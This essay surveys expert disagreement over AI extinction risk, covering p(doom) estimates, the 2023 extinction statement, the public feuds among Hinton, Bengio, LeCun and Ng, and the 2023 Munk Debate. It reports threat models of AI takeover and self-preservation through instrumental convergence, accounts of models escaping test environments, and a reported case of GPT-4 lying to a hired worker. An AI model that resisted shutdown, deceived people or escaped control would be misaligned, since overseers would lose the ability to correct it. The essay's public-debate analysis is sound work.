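# Expert disagreement about AI extinction risk, and the public feuds around it

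## The question in dispute and the people who dispute it

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's artificial intelligence (AI). Hinton and Bengio now think AI may end humanity. LeCun is not worried about that "at all", according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). The three men worked on the same ideas for decades and can read the same papers, so their disagreement is hard to explain by one side's ignorance of how the systems work.

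Company founders, investors, government officials and researchers who consider the whole subject a distraction have also joined the argument. The argument has been loud since 2023, when hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. It grew louder in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* (2026), Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over.

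### Five questions that sound like one

An argument about AI and extinction usually mixes five questions:

1. Could AI cause the extinction of humanity?
2. How likely is that?
3. By when?
4. Does preventing it deserve priority over other problems, including the harm that AI already does?
5. What should governments do about it?

Two engineers could both say yes when asked whether some future AI system could kill everyone, yet disagree about how likely that is and what to do about it. One might put the chance at 10% before 2050, consider it by far the most important problem, and want a treaty to halt the most advanced work. The other might put it at one in a thousand over the whole century, prefer to spend the money on pandemics, and think a halt would mostly delay new medicines.

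Even if people agreed on the odds, they could still disagree about what to do. Hinton gives odds of 10% to 20% that AI will destroy humanity over the coming decades. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, calls that figure "not grounded on science". According to Constantin (2026) in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, Hinton replied that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The analogy reasonably supports the view that a risk well below 50% can deserve drastic caution. It is less useful as a guide to policy, because a passenger who doesn't board loses very little, whereas Huang thinks the world would lose a lot by holding back on AI. In Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026), he argued that scaring workers and companies away from AI is the greater danger.

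Huang called it irresponsible to predict humanity's destruction within a few years, in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. Hinton has since replied that it would be irresponsible for researchers who believe in the danger to keep quiet, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父辛顿公开反驳黄仁勋* (2026).

Some people who reject the extinction claim still want caution. According to The Next Web, Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, knows of no realistic scenario in which AI kills all humans, but he sees cyberattacks and disinformation as serious risks. Huang has said that AI labs that don't have control of their systems should not release them.

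People in this dispute also have different time frames in mind. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, set out to rebut a claim about the next five years, so a reader could accept the whole rebuttal and still fear extinction by 2060. Bengio's timetable is longer than Coxon's. He told Fortune (2025) that major risks could start to appear in five to ten years, though he advised people to prepare for them to arrive sooner.

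### The basic terms

Extinction means the death of all humans. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or any collapse from which humanity never recovers. A plague that killed nine people in ten would be neither if the survivors rebuilt. Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, lists the loss of control to rogue AIs as one of three sources of catastrophic risk, along with chaos that weak actors cause with powerful tools and the concentration of power among strong actors.

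Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Definitions vary, so two people who predict different dates for AGI may just be defining it differently. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every domain. Most arguments that AI could cause human extinction concern superintelligence or something close to it, and few people on any side think that today's systems could cause it.

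Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. According to 董's *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*, Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that alignment matters because an AI that wanted to wipe out humanity would have countless ways to do it. He said developers therefore have to work out how to build one that doesn't want to.

The usual explanation of why an AI system would want to wipe out humanity is instrumental convergence, the argument that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. For example, an AI system whose only task is to cure a disease can't do so once someone has switched it off. If it can make long plans and picks whichever one best serves the task, it will favor plans in which it stays on and acquires money and computing power to speed up the work. People who might switch it off, or who want the same resources for something else, are then obstacles.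 The argument doesn't require the system to hate humans or be conscious.

Bengio relies on a version of the argument. According to a summary of his case by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, he can imagine developers building self-preserving systems on purpose, but he thinks the drive is more likely to arise by accident from a goal that looked innocuous. LeCun has long replied that a machine will not try to preserve itself unless somebody builds in that drive. The argument also depends on three conditions, any of which a sceptic can reject: the system must plan over long periods, its goal must leave out any deference to the people in charge, and it must be capable enough to win.

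### What p(doom) measures

People in the field often give their view as a single number, their "p(doom)". The term seems to come from a 2009 comment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, and it reached the general press in 2023. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* defines it as a person's best guess at how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe or some other doomsday, and adds that some people mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Estimates range from almost zero to near certainty. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has said 99.99%, and Elon Musk has said around 20%. LeCun considers any figure a wild guess, and doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

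These people's estimates often describe different events, so the numbers alone are a poor way to rank how worried they are. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has estimated a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the same company, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Amodei's range reaches higher, but Hubinger may well be more pessimistic about extinction, since a catastrophic outcome can leave most people alive. In a 2023 essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave about a 20% chance of an AI takeover and a nearly 50% chance that humanity somehow ruins its future for good within ten years of building powerful AI. Either number could be listed as his p(doom). The ten years in the second estimate begin when powerful AI is built, so for someone who thinks that is far off,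 the estimate implies little about the next decade.

Hinton's figures show the same drift in one person. In 2025 he gave a 10% to 20% chance of AI eventually taking control away from humans, TechSpot reported. That July he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was not unreasonable, according to 董. The range that Huang attacked concerned extinction over the coming decades. Taken literally, Hinton's statements about control and extinction would together suggest that an AI takeover nearly always kills everyone, a strong claim that he probably did not mean to make. Axios notes that he has told CNN that anybody who offers such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". His numbers are best read as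 meaning that the risk is high enough to act on.

A clear definition and a deadline would fix only part of this. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group, argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance, and that for AI, ignorance is much the larger of the two.

Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. A sensible estimate of the chance of rolling a star is 1/3, because a third of the faces you have seen have one. Lohn uses "Belief" for how far the evidence positively supports a star, which is 1/6 because you know that one of the six faces has one. He uses "Plausibility" for how far a star remains possible, which is 4/6 because you can rule out only the two blanks. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes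 entirely from the three faces you haven't seen.

Lohn then writes an expert's position on AI as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the probability is C/(C + N). The last formula leaves out I, so p(doom) doesn't reflect ignorance. An expert with C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and I = 0 has a probability of 0.25, and so does an expert with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996. A minister who hears "25%" from both can't tell that the first claims to know the odds and the second has hardly any evidence in either direction.

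The same arithmetic can obscure what a disagreement is about. Lohn takes a forecasting study in which a sceptical group gave a probability of 0.001 and a concerned group gave one 250 times higher, 0.25. Both groups could hold the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, if the sceptics had N = 0.4995 and the concerned group N = 0.0015. They would then agree about the evidence for catastrophe and differ only over the evidence against it and how much remains unknown. Lohn does not think this happened, because the groups' stated reasons suggest that they also differed over the evidence for catastrophe. But he points out that nobody asked the question that would have distinguished the two cases. He wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, and to ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against catastrophe.

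The proposal has drawbacks, and Lohn admits several. Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to put numbers on the unknowable, analysts have had less practice with them than with probabilities, and the rival rules for combining several experts' answers can give quite different results. A government deciding how much to spend will probably still want something like a single number. The criticism also helps the sceptics less than they might hope, because great ignorance makes Plausibility very high. Huang and Hinton agree, more or less, that the 10% has no firm basis. Huang concludes that people should stop repeating it, while Hinton thinks the risk is hard to estimate because nobody has ever built something that might be cleverer than its makers, and he finds that alarming in itself.

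### The people and their stakes

The scientists who warn include Hinton, Bengio and many employees of the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, so his main stake now is his reputation. Bengio runs LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI and started with $30 million. Fortune (2026) reported that its backers include the Gates Foundation and two funders that specialise in existential risk, Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute. It would struggle to raise money if everyone stopped worrying. Yet Bengio said in the same interview that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year, which someone trying to spread alarm would not say, though it also promotes LawZero's research. Hubinger and his colleagues have salaries, and often shares, that depend on the companies whose products they fear.

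LeCun and Marcus are the best-known scientists who doubt the extinction risk. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta and now has his own company, AMI Labs. He argues that current AI does not understand the physical world well enough and that robots will need a completely new kind of system. He made this case in Seoul in October (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). If today's language models turned out to be a short step from superintelligence, he would have been publicly wrong and his company would have bet on the wrong design. Marcus has built much of his reputation, and a newsletter, on pointing out the shortcomings of those models.

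Researchers who study the present harms of AI, such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, focus on bias, surveillance, poor working conditions and false information. Many of them regard talk of extinction as a way of diverting attention from these harms. They compete with people who warn about extinction for research money and lawmakers' attention. Some have suffered professionally for their work. Gebru's job at Google, for example, ended in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models.

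Some founders, chiefly Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, warn about AI while building it. They have more money at stake than any of the scientists. Critics suspect them of regulatory capture, which means shaping the rules to suit their own companies, for example by burdening smaller rivals. Huang has hinted that some companies invoke safety to win favourable regulation. But the warnings can also hurt the companies. LeCun calls them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". In September 2026, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, David Sacks, who chairs the US president's council of science advisers, demanded that it pause the sale pending an investigation of Coxon's claims.

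Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm backs AI companies, is among the investors and officials who reject the warnings, and has put his p(doom) at zero. Huang shares the view and has a clear financial interest in it, since Nvidia sells the chips that run most advanced AI and a slowdown would reduce its sales. Axios (2026) observed that he also has influence with the Trump administration, so his opinion carries more weight than most. Officials have national power and their own policies at stake. Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's chief technology officer, dismissed Coxon's message as part of a "doom loop" and trusted the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government to limit the harm. At the time, his department was in court with Anthropic over limits on military use of the company's models, and had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work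 away from the company.

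## The 2023 extinction statement and the quarrel it started

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group, published a 22-word statement. It said that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", and gave pandemics and nuclear war as examples. Hinton and Bengio signed it, but LeCun did not. Five months later he publicly told his two old colleagues that they were helping companies take control of the field.

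### One sentence in place of a letter

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, started the project. He has since told Canada's parliament that for most of his career human extinction was taboo in AI research, and that people feared bringing it up would hurt their careers. He proposed a single sentence because he hoped more people would agree to it than to a letter.

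In March 2023 another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed it, including Elon Musk, but few of them worked at the leading labs. Anyone who feared AI but thought a pause was unworkable had to stay off the list. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that he had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because it would dilute the message. He first sent the one-sentence extinction statement to a few prominent scientists, including Hinton. It then spread to the labs, where employees added their names.

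In their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers said they hoped to move the subject further into the "overton window", the range of opinions people can voice in public without seeming absurd. The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives a second aim, to create "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried. A worried researcher may keep quiet because she assumes her colleagues would laugh. She has less reason to stay silent once she has seen their names on a list and knows they have seen it too. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such concerns only in private.

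More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the first day. They included the heads of the three leading AI companies: Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, also signed, as did professors at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Signers from outside the field included Bill Gates, the climate writer Bill McKibben and Angela Kane, a former UN disarmament chief. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) adds that staff confirmed signatures by email or in person, and that no leader from Meta had signed.

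### What 22 words left out

The statement assumes that AI could cause extinction and says that preventing it should be a priority. It gives no probability, date or remedy, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it. The word "alongside" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the risk from AI is as serious as nuclear war or only that it belongs on the same list.

The signatories favoured very different remedies. Two weeks before the statement, Altman had told a US Senate subcommittee that AI needed government regulation, and he supported licences for the makers of the most advanced models. He and two colleagues at OpenAI had also proposed an international body like the one that monitors nuclear energy. Krueger has told Canada's parliament that one simple way to stop the race to superintelligence would be to get rid of advanced AI chips, which OpenAI can't exist without, and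 the factories that make them.

Some signatories disliked the general mood of alarm. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, signed the statement, but in October 2023 his website, Schneier on Security, carried *AI Risks*, an essay that calls such warnings "doomsaying" and criticizes a tech elite with enormous power over the public conversation for amplifying them.

The Center's press release described the coalition as "establishing" extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems, which was more than the statement could support. A list of eminent signatories is good evidence that a worry is respectable but weaker evidence that it is correct, and it doesn't show how many equally eminent people read the statement and declined to sign.

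### The first objections

Andrew Ng was among those who disagreed. He had co-founded Google Brain, Google's deep-learning team, and had taught Altman at Stanford. A week after the statement, Ng (2023) wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he respected Hinton and Bengio but struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He did see other risks, including bias, lost jobs and the concentration of power.

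Ng also drew on Marc Andreessen's argument that every new technology sets off a moral panic, and pointed to old fears that elevators would cause brain fever. He cited Chris Manning, another AI researcher, who had said that a large, quiet majority in the field did not share the alarm. The elevator panic is evidence of how people react to new machines, but it has little bearing on what a superintelligent system could do. Manning's majority may well exist, but Ng gave no count to support the claim. The best part of the letter is the end, where Ng promised to talk to people who believed in the risk and report what he found.

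An essay in the magazine Noema took the objection about speculation further. It argued that the unknowns multiply as forecasts reach further ahead, which makes planning around them impractical, and that real challenges deserve the attention. That is a fair reason to distrust a detailed plan for governing a machine nobody has designed, but a poor one for refusing cheap precautions, such as funding safety research, that would help under many different forecasts.

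In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on the same day as the statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) accepted that recent progress might have raised the chance of extinction. They denied that this made preventing it a global priority, which they said had to be urgent as well as important. If existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they argued, the company leaders who signed should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything to governments. But if the danger depends on a scientific advance that nobody can foresee, as they thought most signatories believed, they argued that harms already under way should come first. They added that a malicious or reckless person using AI would become dangerous well before an AI acting by itself.

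The dilemma leaves out a middle case. If the dangerous system is ten years away and the institutions to control it take ten years to build, no one needs to switch anything off today, but the work of building them is already urgent. Hendrycks made a similar argument in the press release when he said that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19. Lazar and colleagues come close to accepting this argument, since they wanted extreme risks to be part of the conversation and asked for institutions that could handle both extreme risks and present harms. They disagreed with the more moderate signatories mostly about which risks to put first and emphasize, and about whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms, which is an old complaint.

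Others asked why the companies had signed. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) reported two suspicions on the day of publication. The newspaper's columnist Brian Merchant had argued in March that apocalyptic warnings were good marketing for someone in Altman's position, because they advertise how powerful the product is. The writer Alex Kantrowitz called the Center's funding opaque and wondered whether the campaign was connected to executives' calls for regulation. Social media companies such as Facebook had asked for rules before, and had a say when lawmakers wrote them.

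The suspicion about regulation had some support, since Altman was asking for licensing that month. Lazar and colleagues thought the industry's proposals would entrench its leaders. But the suspicion applies only to signatories with a commercial interest, and doesn't explain why a retired professor or a climate writer signed.

### October 2023

The quarrel broke out in the weeks before the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at the start of November. Both camps had reason to speak up because governments were about to discuss rules.

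The quarrel began politely on Facebook in mid-October. LeCun, then still at Meta, called on the "silent majority" of AI scientists who trusted the technology to say so. According to VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio clash*, Bengio replied that nobody yet knew how to design a powerful AI system that was safe, and compared open release of such systems to handing out dangerous weapons. LeCun answered that engineers should design for safety instead of imagining catastrophes, that plenty of money already went into that work, and that the weapons comparison failed because AI exists to enhance human intelligence. Both men argued about the claim itself and said little about each other's motives.

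On 24 October, Hinton, Bengio and 22 other academics signed a letter asking companies and governments to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, whereas the May statement had included no such figure. The Next Web's *‘We may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI,’ warn top academics* (2023) connected the letter to the coming summit.

Ng reported back the next day in his newsletter, The Batch (2023). He had asked people who were worried about AI how it could cause extinction. They told him someone might use AI to make a biological weapon, or an AI system might wipe out humanity through inattention, as humans have wiped out other species. Ng found these accounts "frustratingly vague" and thought they amounted to "it could happen". He wrote that he could not prove AI would never cause extinction, any more than he could prove that radio waves from Earth would never lead hostile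 aliens here.

So far he was addressing the claim, and his complaint about vagueness was a good one, because nobody can test a scenario that leaves out the steps. The comparison with aliens is weaker. It works only if the two dangers are about equally unlikely, which is the point in dispute, and companies were spending billions of dollars to develop AI but not to attract aliens.

In the same letter, Ng accepted that many worried people were sincere but wrote that others had money to gain: individuals could earn speaking fees, nonprofits could raise funds, and politicians could collect campaign contributions by acting tough on technology companies. Lobbyists for some large companies wanted governments to require licences for large models, which would hurt developers who give their models away.

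The argument then moved to X, where on 29 October Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, asked LeCun for arguments instead of acronyms. He thanked the British prime minister and the president of the European Commission for seeing that the case for existential risk "can't be refuted with snark and corporate lobbying alone". Tegmark listed famous people who believed in the risk and suggested that LeCun's side was lobbying, but he offered no argument about the risk himself.

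In a reply reproduced by DailyAI, LeCun wrote that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were the ones "doing massive corporate lobbying" and attempting regulatory capture. He told Tegmark that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open AI research. Besides attacking the three executives' motives, LeCun argued that if they succeeded, a few companies would control AI and therefore what people read and watch, a claim that deserves an answer whatever the executives' motives were.

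Ng's interview with the *Australian Financial Review* came out at about the same time and was blunter than his newsletter. He said some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source software, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". As the press reported it, the interview was almost entirely about the companies' motives. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) noted that he named nobody.

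Hinton replied on 31 October that Ng was calling the idea of extinction a big-tech conspiracy, and he cited his own resignation as a counterexample: "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat." This is a strong answer to the charge about motive, at least in Hinton's own case, because someone who wanted to protect Google's market position would be unlikely to resign from the company.

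Hinton's resignation from Google is a weaker reply to Ng than it seems. Ng had accused large companies, and had written six days earlier that many worried people were sincere. Google could find Hinton's warnings useful even if he was completely honest. His resignation shows that he believed in the danger enough to give up a job. That is a reason to listen to his arguments, but it isn't evidence that extinction is more likely, and his post didn't include the arguments.

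LeCun seemed to see this. He replied that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open models. By saying "inadvertently," he conceded Hinton's good faith and moved the argument from motives to effects. Hinton responded sarcastically to the part about open models: "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer." His serious point, which Bengio had also made on Facebook, was that once anyone can download a dangerous thing, nobody can take it back. LeCun's side could fairly respond that, unlike a bomb, an AI model has many harmless uses.

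LeCun was less careful about the companies. On the same day he wrote that at least one big technology company, meaning his employer, was releasing its models openly and "not lying about AI existential risk". According to VentureBeat, he then added that "lying" was a big word that he hadn't used, though his post had plainly implied that other companies were lying. He also said that some of the executives were "genuinely worried" but wrong. He thought they had a "superiority complex" that led them to trust only themselves with AI and to believe that superhuman AI was around the corner. This differed from Ng's accusation that companies were spreading fear for profit, because LeCun thought these executives had talked themselves into the fear.

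Nobody in these posts applied the same test to LeCun and Ng. Meta gave its models away, so limits on open release would have hurt Meta more than OpenAI. Ng runs a fund that invests in AI start-ups, and his newsletter had complained that fear was putting off students at one of the fund's companies. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but if both men had applied their rule for others to themselves, they would have had to allow for these interests.

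By 1 November the exchange had turned to policy. LeCun wrote that he accepted regulation of AI products, and thought it necessary for uses such as driving assistance, but opposed regulating research and development, especially through limits on computing power. When CNBC asked Hassabis about LeCun's charge, he denied that Google DeepMind sought regulatory capture. He said that present harms such as misinformation needed attention, as did misuse and the longer-term risks of AGI. He added that the world should start discussing rules for superintelligence early.

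Bengio stayed closer to the claim than the others. A few days earlier, he had written in Canada's *Globe and Mail* that his apprehension grew as he watched language models improve, and that thinking about his grandson's future kept him up at night. The friendships survived, and LeCun posted a photograph of himself with Hinton and Bengio, with a caption saying that people can disagree about important things and still be good friends.

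### The declarations of 2025

Hinton and Bengio have since signed declarations that ask for specific action. In September 2025 the journalist and Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa presented a call for AI "red lines" at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that they would prohibit everywhere. The call gave examples, such as letting AI systems copy themselves without human control, but left the choice to governments. Days later Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally.

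The Future of Life Institute went further on 22 October 2025 with its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely and keep control, and strong public support. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* notes that the letter lists extinction alongside the loss of freedom and dignity, so a person could support the ban without thinking that AI will kill anyone. The institute also published a poll of 2,000 American adults, 64% of whom thought that work on superhuman AI should stop until it is proven safe or should be banned outright (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

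More than 700 people had signed at the launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and the Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000. The notable signatories it lists include Steve Bannon, the former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are also on the list. It does not include Altman, Hassabis or Amodei, who all signed the 2023 statement.

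The organisers of the 2023 statement would have predicted roughly this result. Company leaders signed their statement, which proposed no remedy and so required nothing of the companies. They did not sign the later call for a ban, which would have stopped their most ambitious work, although many people who had never programmed did. This gives some support to anyone who suspected in 2023 that the executives' signatures committed them to little. The executives could answer that they consider the risk real but a ban the wrong way to reduce it, a consistent position that the 2023 wording allowed.

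### Hinton, Bengio and Ng in 2026

Bengio told Fortune that his mood has improved, but his main demands have barely changed since the argument on Facebook. *Safety vs Innovation?* (Daou, 2026) summarises them as stronger governance and much more investment in safety research, and reports that he still worries about AI systems outsmarting human oversight and about the open release of powerful models. He now chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose 2026 edition lists loss of control as one of eight threats, alongside more familiar ones such as cyberattacks and labour market disruption.

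Ng has become more dismissive of fears of AI catastrophe. In June 2023 he wrote that he felt an ethical duty to keep an open mind. That December, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, he told a US Senate forum that such fears were "vastly overhyped". By Halloween 2024, in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he was explaining why knowledgeable people held them, starting with what they stood to gain from creating fear.

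Hinton, Ng and Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford researcher behind the image database ImageNet, shared a stage in Las Vegas in August 2026. Buntz (2026) reports in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* that Hinton could now point to published accounts from both OpenAI and Anthropic of models getting out of closed test environments. Ng accepted that AI brings cybersecurity risks but rejected the story that it is turning into "a separate species that could take over the world". He said that people know so much about their own lives and businesses that he saw no plausible way for AI to catch up for many decades.

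Ng also repeated the 2023 charge, saying that the companies that had warned of extinction were now lobbying for laws against open-weight models. The evidence is mixed. In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules, which would be odd if they had spread fear in order to be regulated. By July 2026, however, the leading labs were campaigning for regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers and security teams for a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. This fits Ng's account, but companies that were honestly worried would also ask for certification. A better test would be whether the labs support rules that cost them more than their smaller rivals.

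Hinton doesn't trust the companies on this subject either. He told the audience in Las Vegas that every industry would like to escape regulation, as tobacco did, and that the AI industry had spent a lot of money persuading people that regulation is a brake, when he thinks it is the steering wheel. Ng fears that the labs will get strict rules and use them to shut out competitors, while Hinton fears that they will persuade governments to regulate too little.

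## The Munk Debate of June 2023

Bengio and LeCun debated in Toronto on 22 June 2023, three weeks after the extinction statement and four months before their quarrel on Facebook. The event sold out Roy Thomson Hall, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023). The motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio spoke for it with Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who later challenged LeCun on X. LeCun spoke against it with Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute.

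Each speaker had six minutes to open and three for a rebuttal. About 40 minutes of open discussion followed, then closing statements. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers more than extinction. Bengio and Tegmark could therefore also argue that people might survive but never regain control of their own affairs.

### The case for the motion

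Griffiths interviewed all four speakers shortly before they went on stage, and The Hub (2023), a Canadian news site, published the transcripts. Tegmark gave three ways AI could wipe people out. In the first, an AI system relentlessly pursues a goal that doesn't quite match ours, much as people who cleared rainforest for money drove species extinct as a by-product. In the second, the AI obeys its owner perfectly, and the owner is someone like a mass shooter who wants to kill as many people as possible.

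Tegmark's third route was competition, in which companies, armies and governments that keep humans in charge lose to those run by AI. People end up neither in control nor economically useful, even though no machine has malfunctioned and nobody meant harm. His opponents replied that AI might not make companies more competitive, and that people had adapted to writing and calculators without losing their agency. Tegmark thought those precedents did not apply to a machine that outdoes people at everything, because people would have nothing left to move on to.

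Bengio put more weight on uncertainty. He argued that the brain is a biological machine, so engineers will almost surely build machines that match it, and that digital machines can also share what they learn much faster than people can. He thought GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had something like intuition but lacked deliberate reasoning. Researchers might add that in a few years or in decades, he said. He also argued that once many people had such AI, somebody would give it harmful instructions, on purpose or by mistake. Finally, he made the argument from instrumental convergence, emphasizing self-preservation.

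Bengio told The Hub that he would worry even if superhuman AI were 20 years away, because governments had needed decades to do "not much" about climate change. Tegmark said in his own interview that many people expected superhuman intelligence within two years or even one, but two years passed without it. Bengio's argument is stronger than Tegmark's claim because it doesn't depend on when superhuman AI arrives.

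### Two different cases against it

LeCun and Mitchell both argued against the motion, but for conflicting reasons. LeCun thought human-level AI was coming, perhaps within 5 to 20 years, and that engineers would make it safe. Mitchell thought human-level AI was too remote to take seriously as a threat.

LeCun saw safety as an ordinary engineering problem. He compared demands for safe superhuman AI to asking for safe turbojets in 1930, before anyone had a working design. He expected engineers to begin with a system about as clever as a mouse, test it in a closed environment where they could switch it off, and only then build something cleverer. His preferred design, "objective-driven AI", would act only to satisfy goals and safety limits that people had built into it. He also denied that intelligence brings a desire to dominate. He told The Hub that baboons and chimpanzees form hierarchies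 because they evolved as social animals, whereas orangutans have no desire to dominate anybody.

Tegmark answered that trial and error works for technologies whose failures people can survive, and that superhuman AI might not be one of them. LeCun replied that nobody would go from a machine as intelligent as a mouse to a superhuman one in a single step. *Munk Debate on AI*, a short commentary from 2025, defends him on this point and suggests that gradual testing may be the most realistic path to safety. That argument depends heavily on whether good behaviour in a weaker system is evidence of how a stronger one will behave. LeCun's orangutan example helps his case less, because Bengio's argument about self-preservation doesn't require any desire to dominate.

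The weakest part of LeCun's case was his confidence in an untested solution. He told The Hub that he had a potential solution but "we don't know if it works", because his team hadn't built it. A few sentences later he said, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried." He added that engineers wouldn't build AI if they couldn't make it safe, and cited nuclear-powered cars as a precedent. But Tegmark's argument about competition concerns technologies that companies and armies can't easily give up while their rivals keep developing them.

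LeCun also called current language models "intrinsically unsafe". He did not believe that making them larger would produce human-level intelligence, but said that if it did, the result would be unsafe too. He bet that more controllable designs would replace language models within five years. The bet runs until mid-2028, and at the end of 2026 the leading systems are still language models. His reassurance therefore applied to designs that the industry has not adopted so far.

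Mitchell had been making her argument since at least 2019, when she wrote in an opinion piece that speculation about a superintelligent "yet strangely mechanical" AI belonged to science fiction and could not serve as a basis for policy. In a 2021 Munk Debates podcast, she opposed the textbook author Stuart Russell on a very similar motion, *The quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks*.

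In Toronto, Mitchell mainly demanded evidence. She told The Hub that AI systems have no desires of their own, and that language models learn passively from text, so they miss what a baby learns by acting on the world. She thought journalists made the systems sound more independent than they were. The *New York Times* had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and lied to him about why. Mitchell looked into the test and found that a person had suggested using a hired worker and had typed everything in, because the model couldn't access the web. Her correction was fair in 2023, but it applies less to today's models, which browse the web and run software for hours at a time, though usually on tasks that people have set.

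She then addressed the scenario in which a machine asked to fix climate change does so by killing everyone. She called this a fallacy of "dumb superintelligence", arguing that a machine smarter than people in every respect would understand what they had meant. She considered misuse by bad actors the only plausible danger, but thought that terrorists could already find instructions for weapons online and that the many layers of a complex society would stop them from destroying it.

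Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who published a long analysis of the debate the following week, objected that "common sense" can mean knowing facts, such as that mice are smaller than elephants, or being moved by rules, such as the rule against murdering a friend and taking his things. A clever sociopath knows the rule and doesn't care, and Byrnes expects the same of an AI unless its makers find a way to prevent it. His objection refutes the claim that a superintelligent machine would necessarily do what we meant, but, as a commenter pointed out in the discussion of another account of the debate, it doesn't establish how likely engineers are to build an uncaring one.

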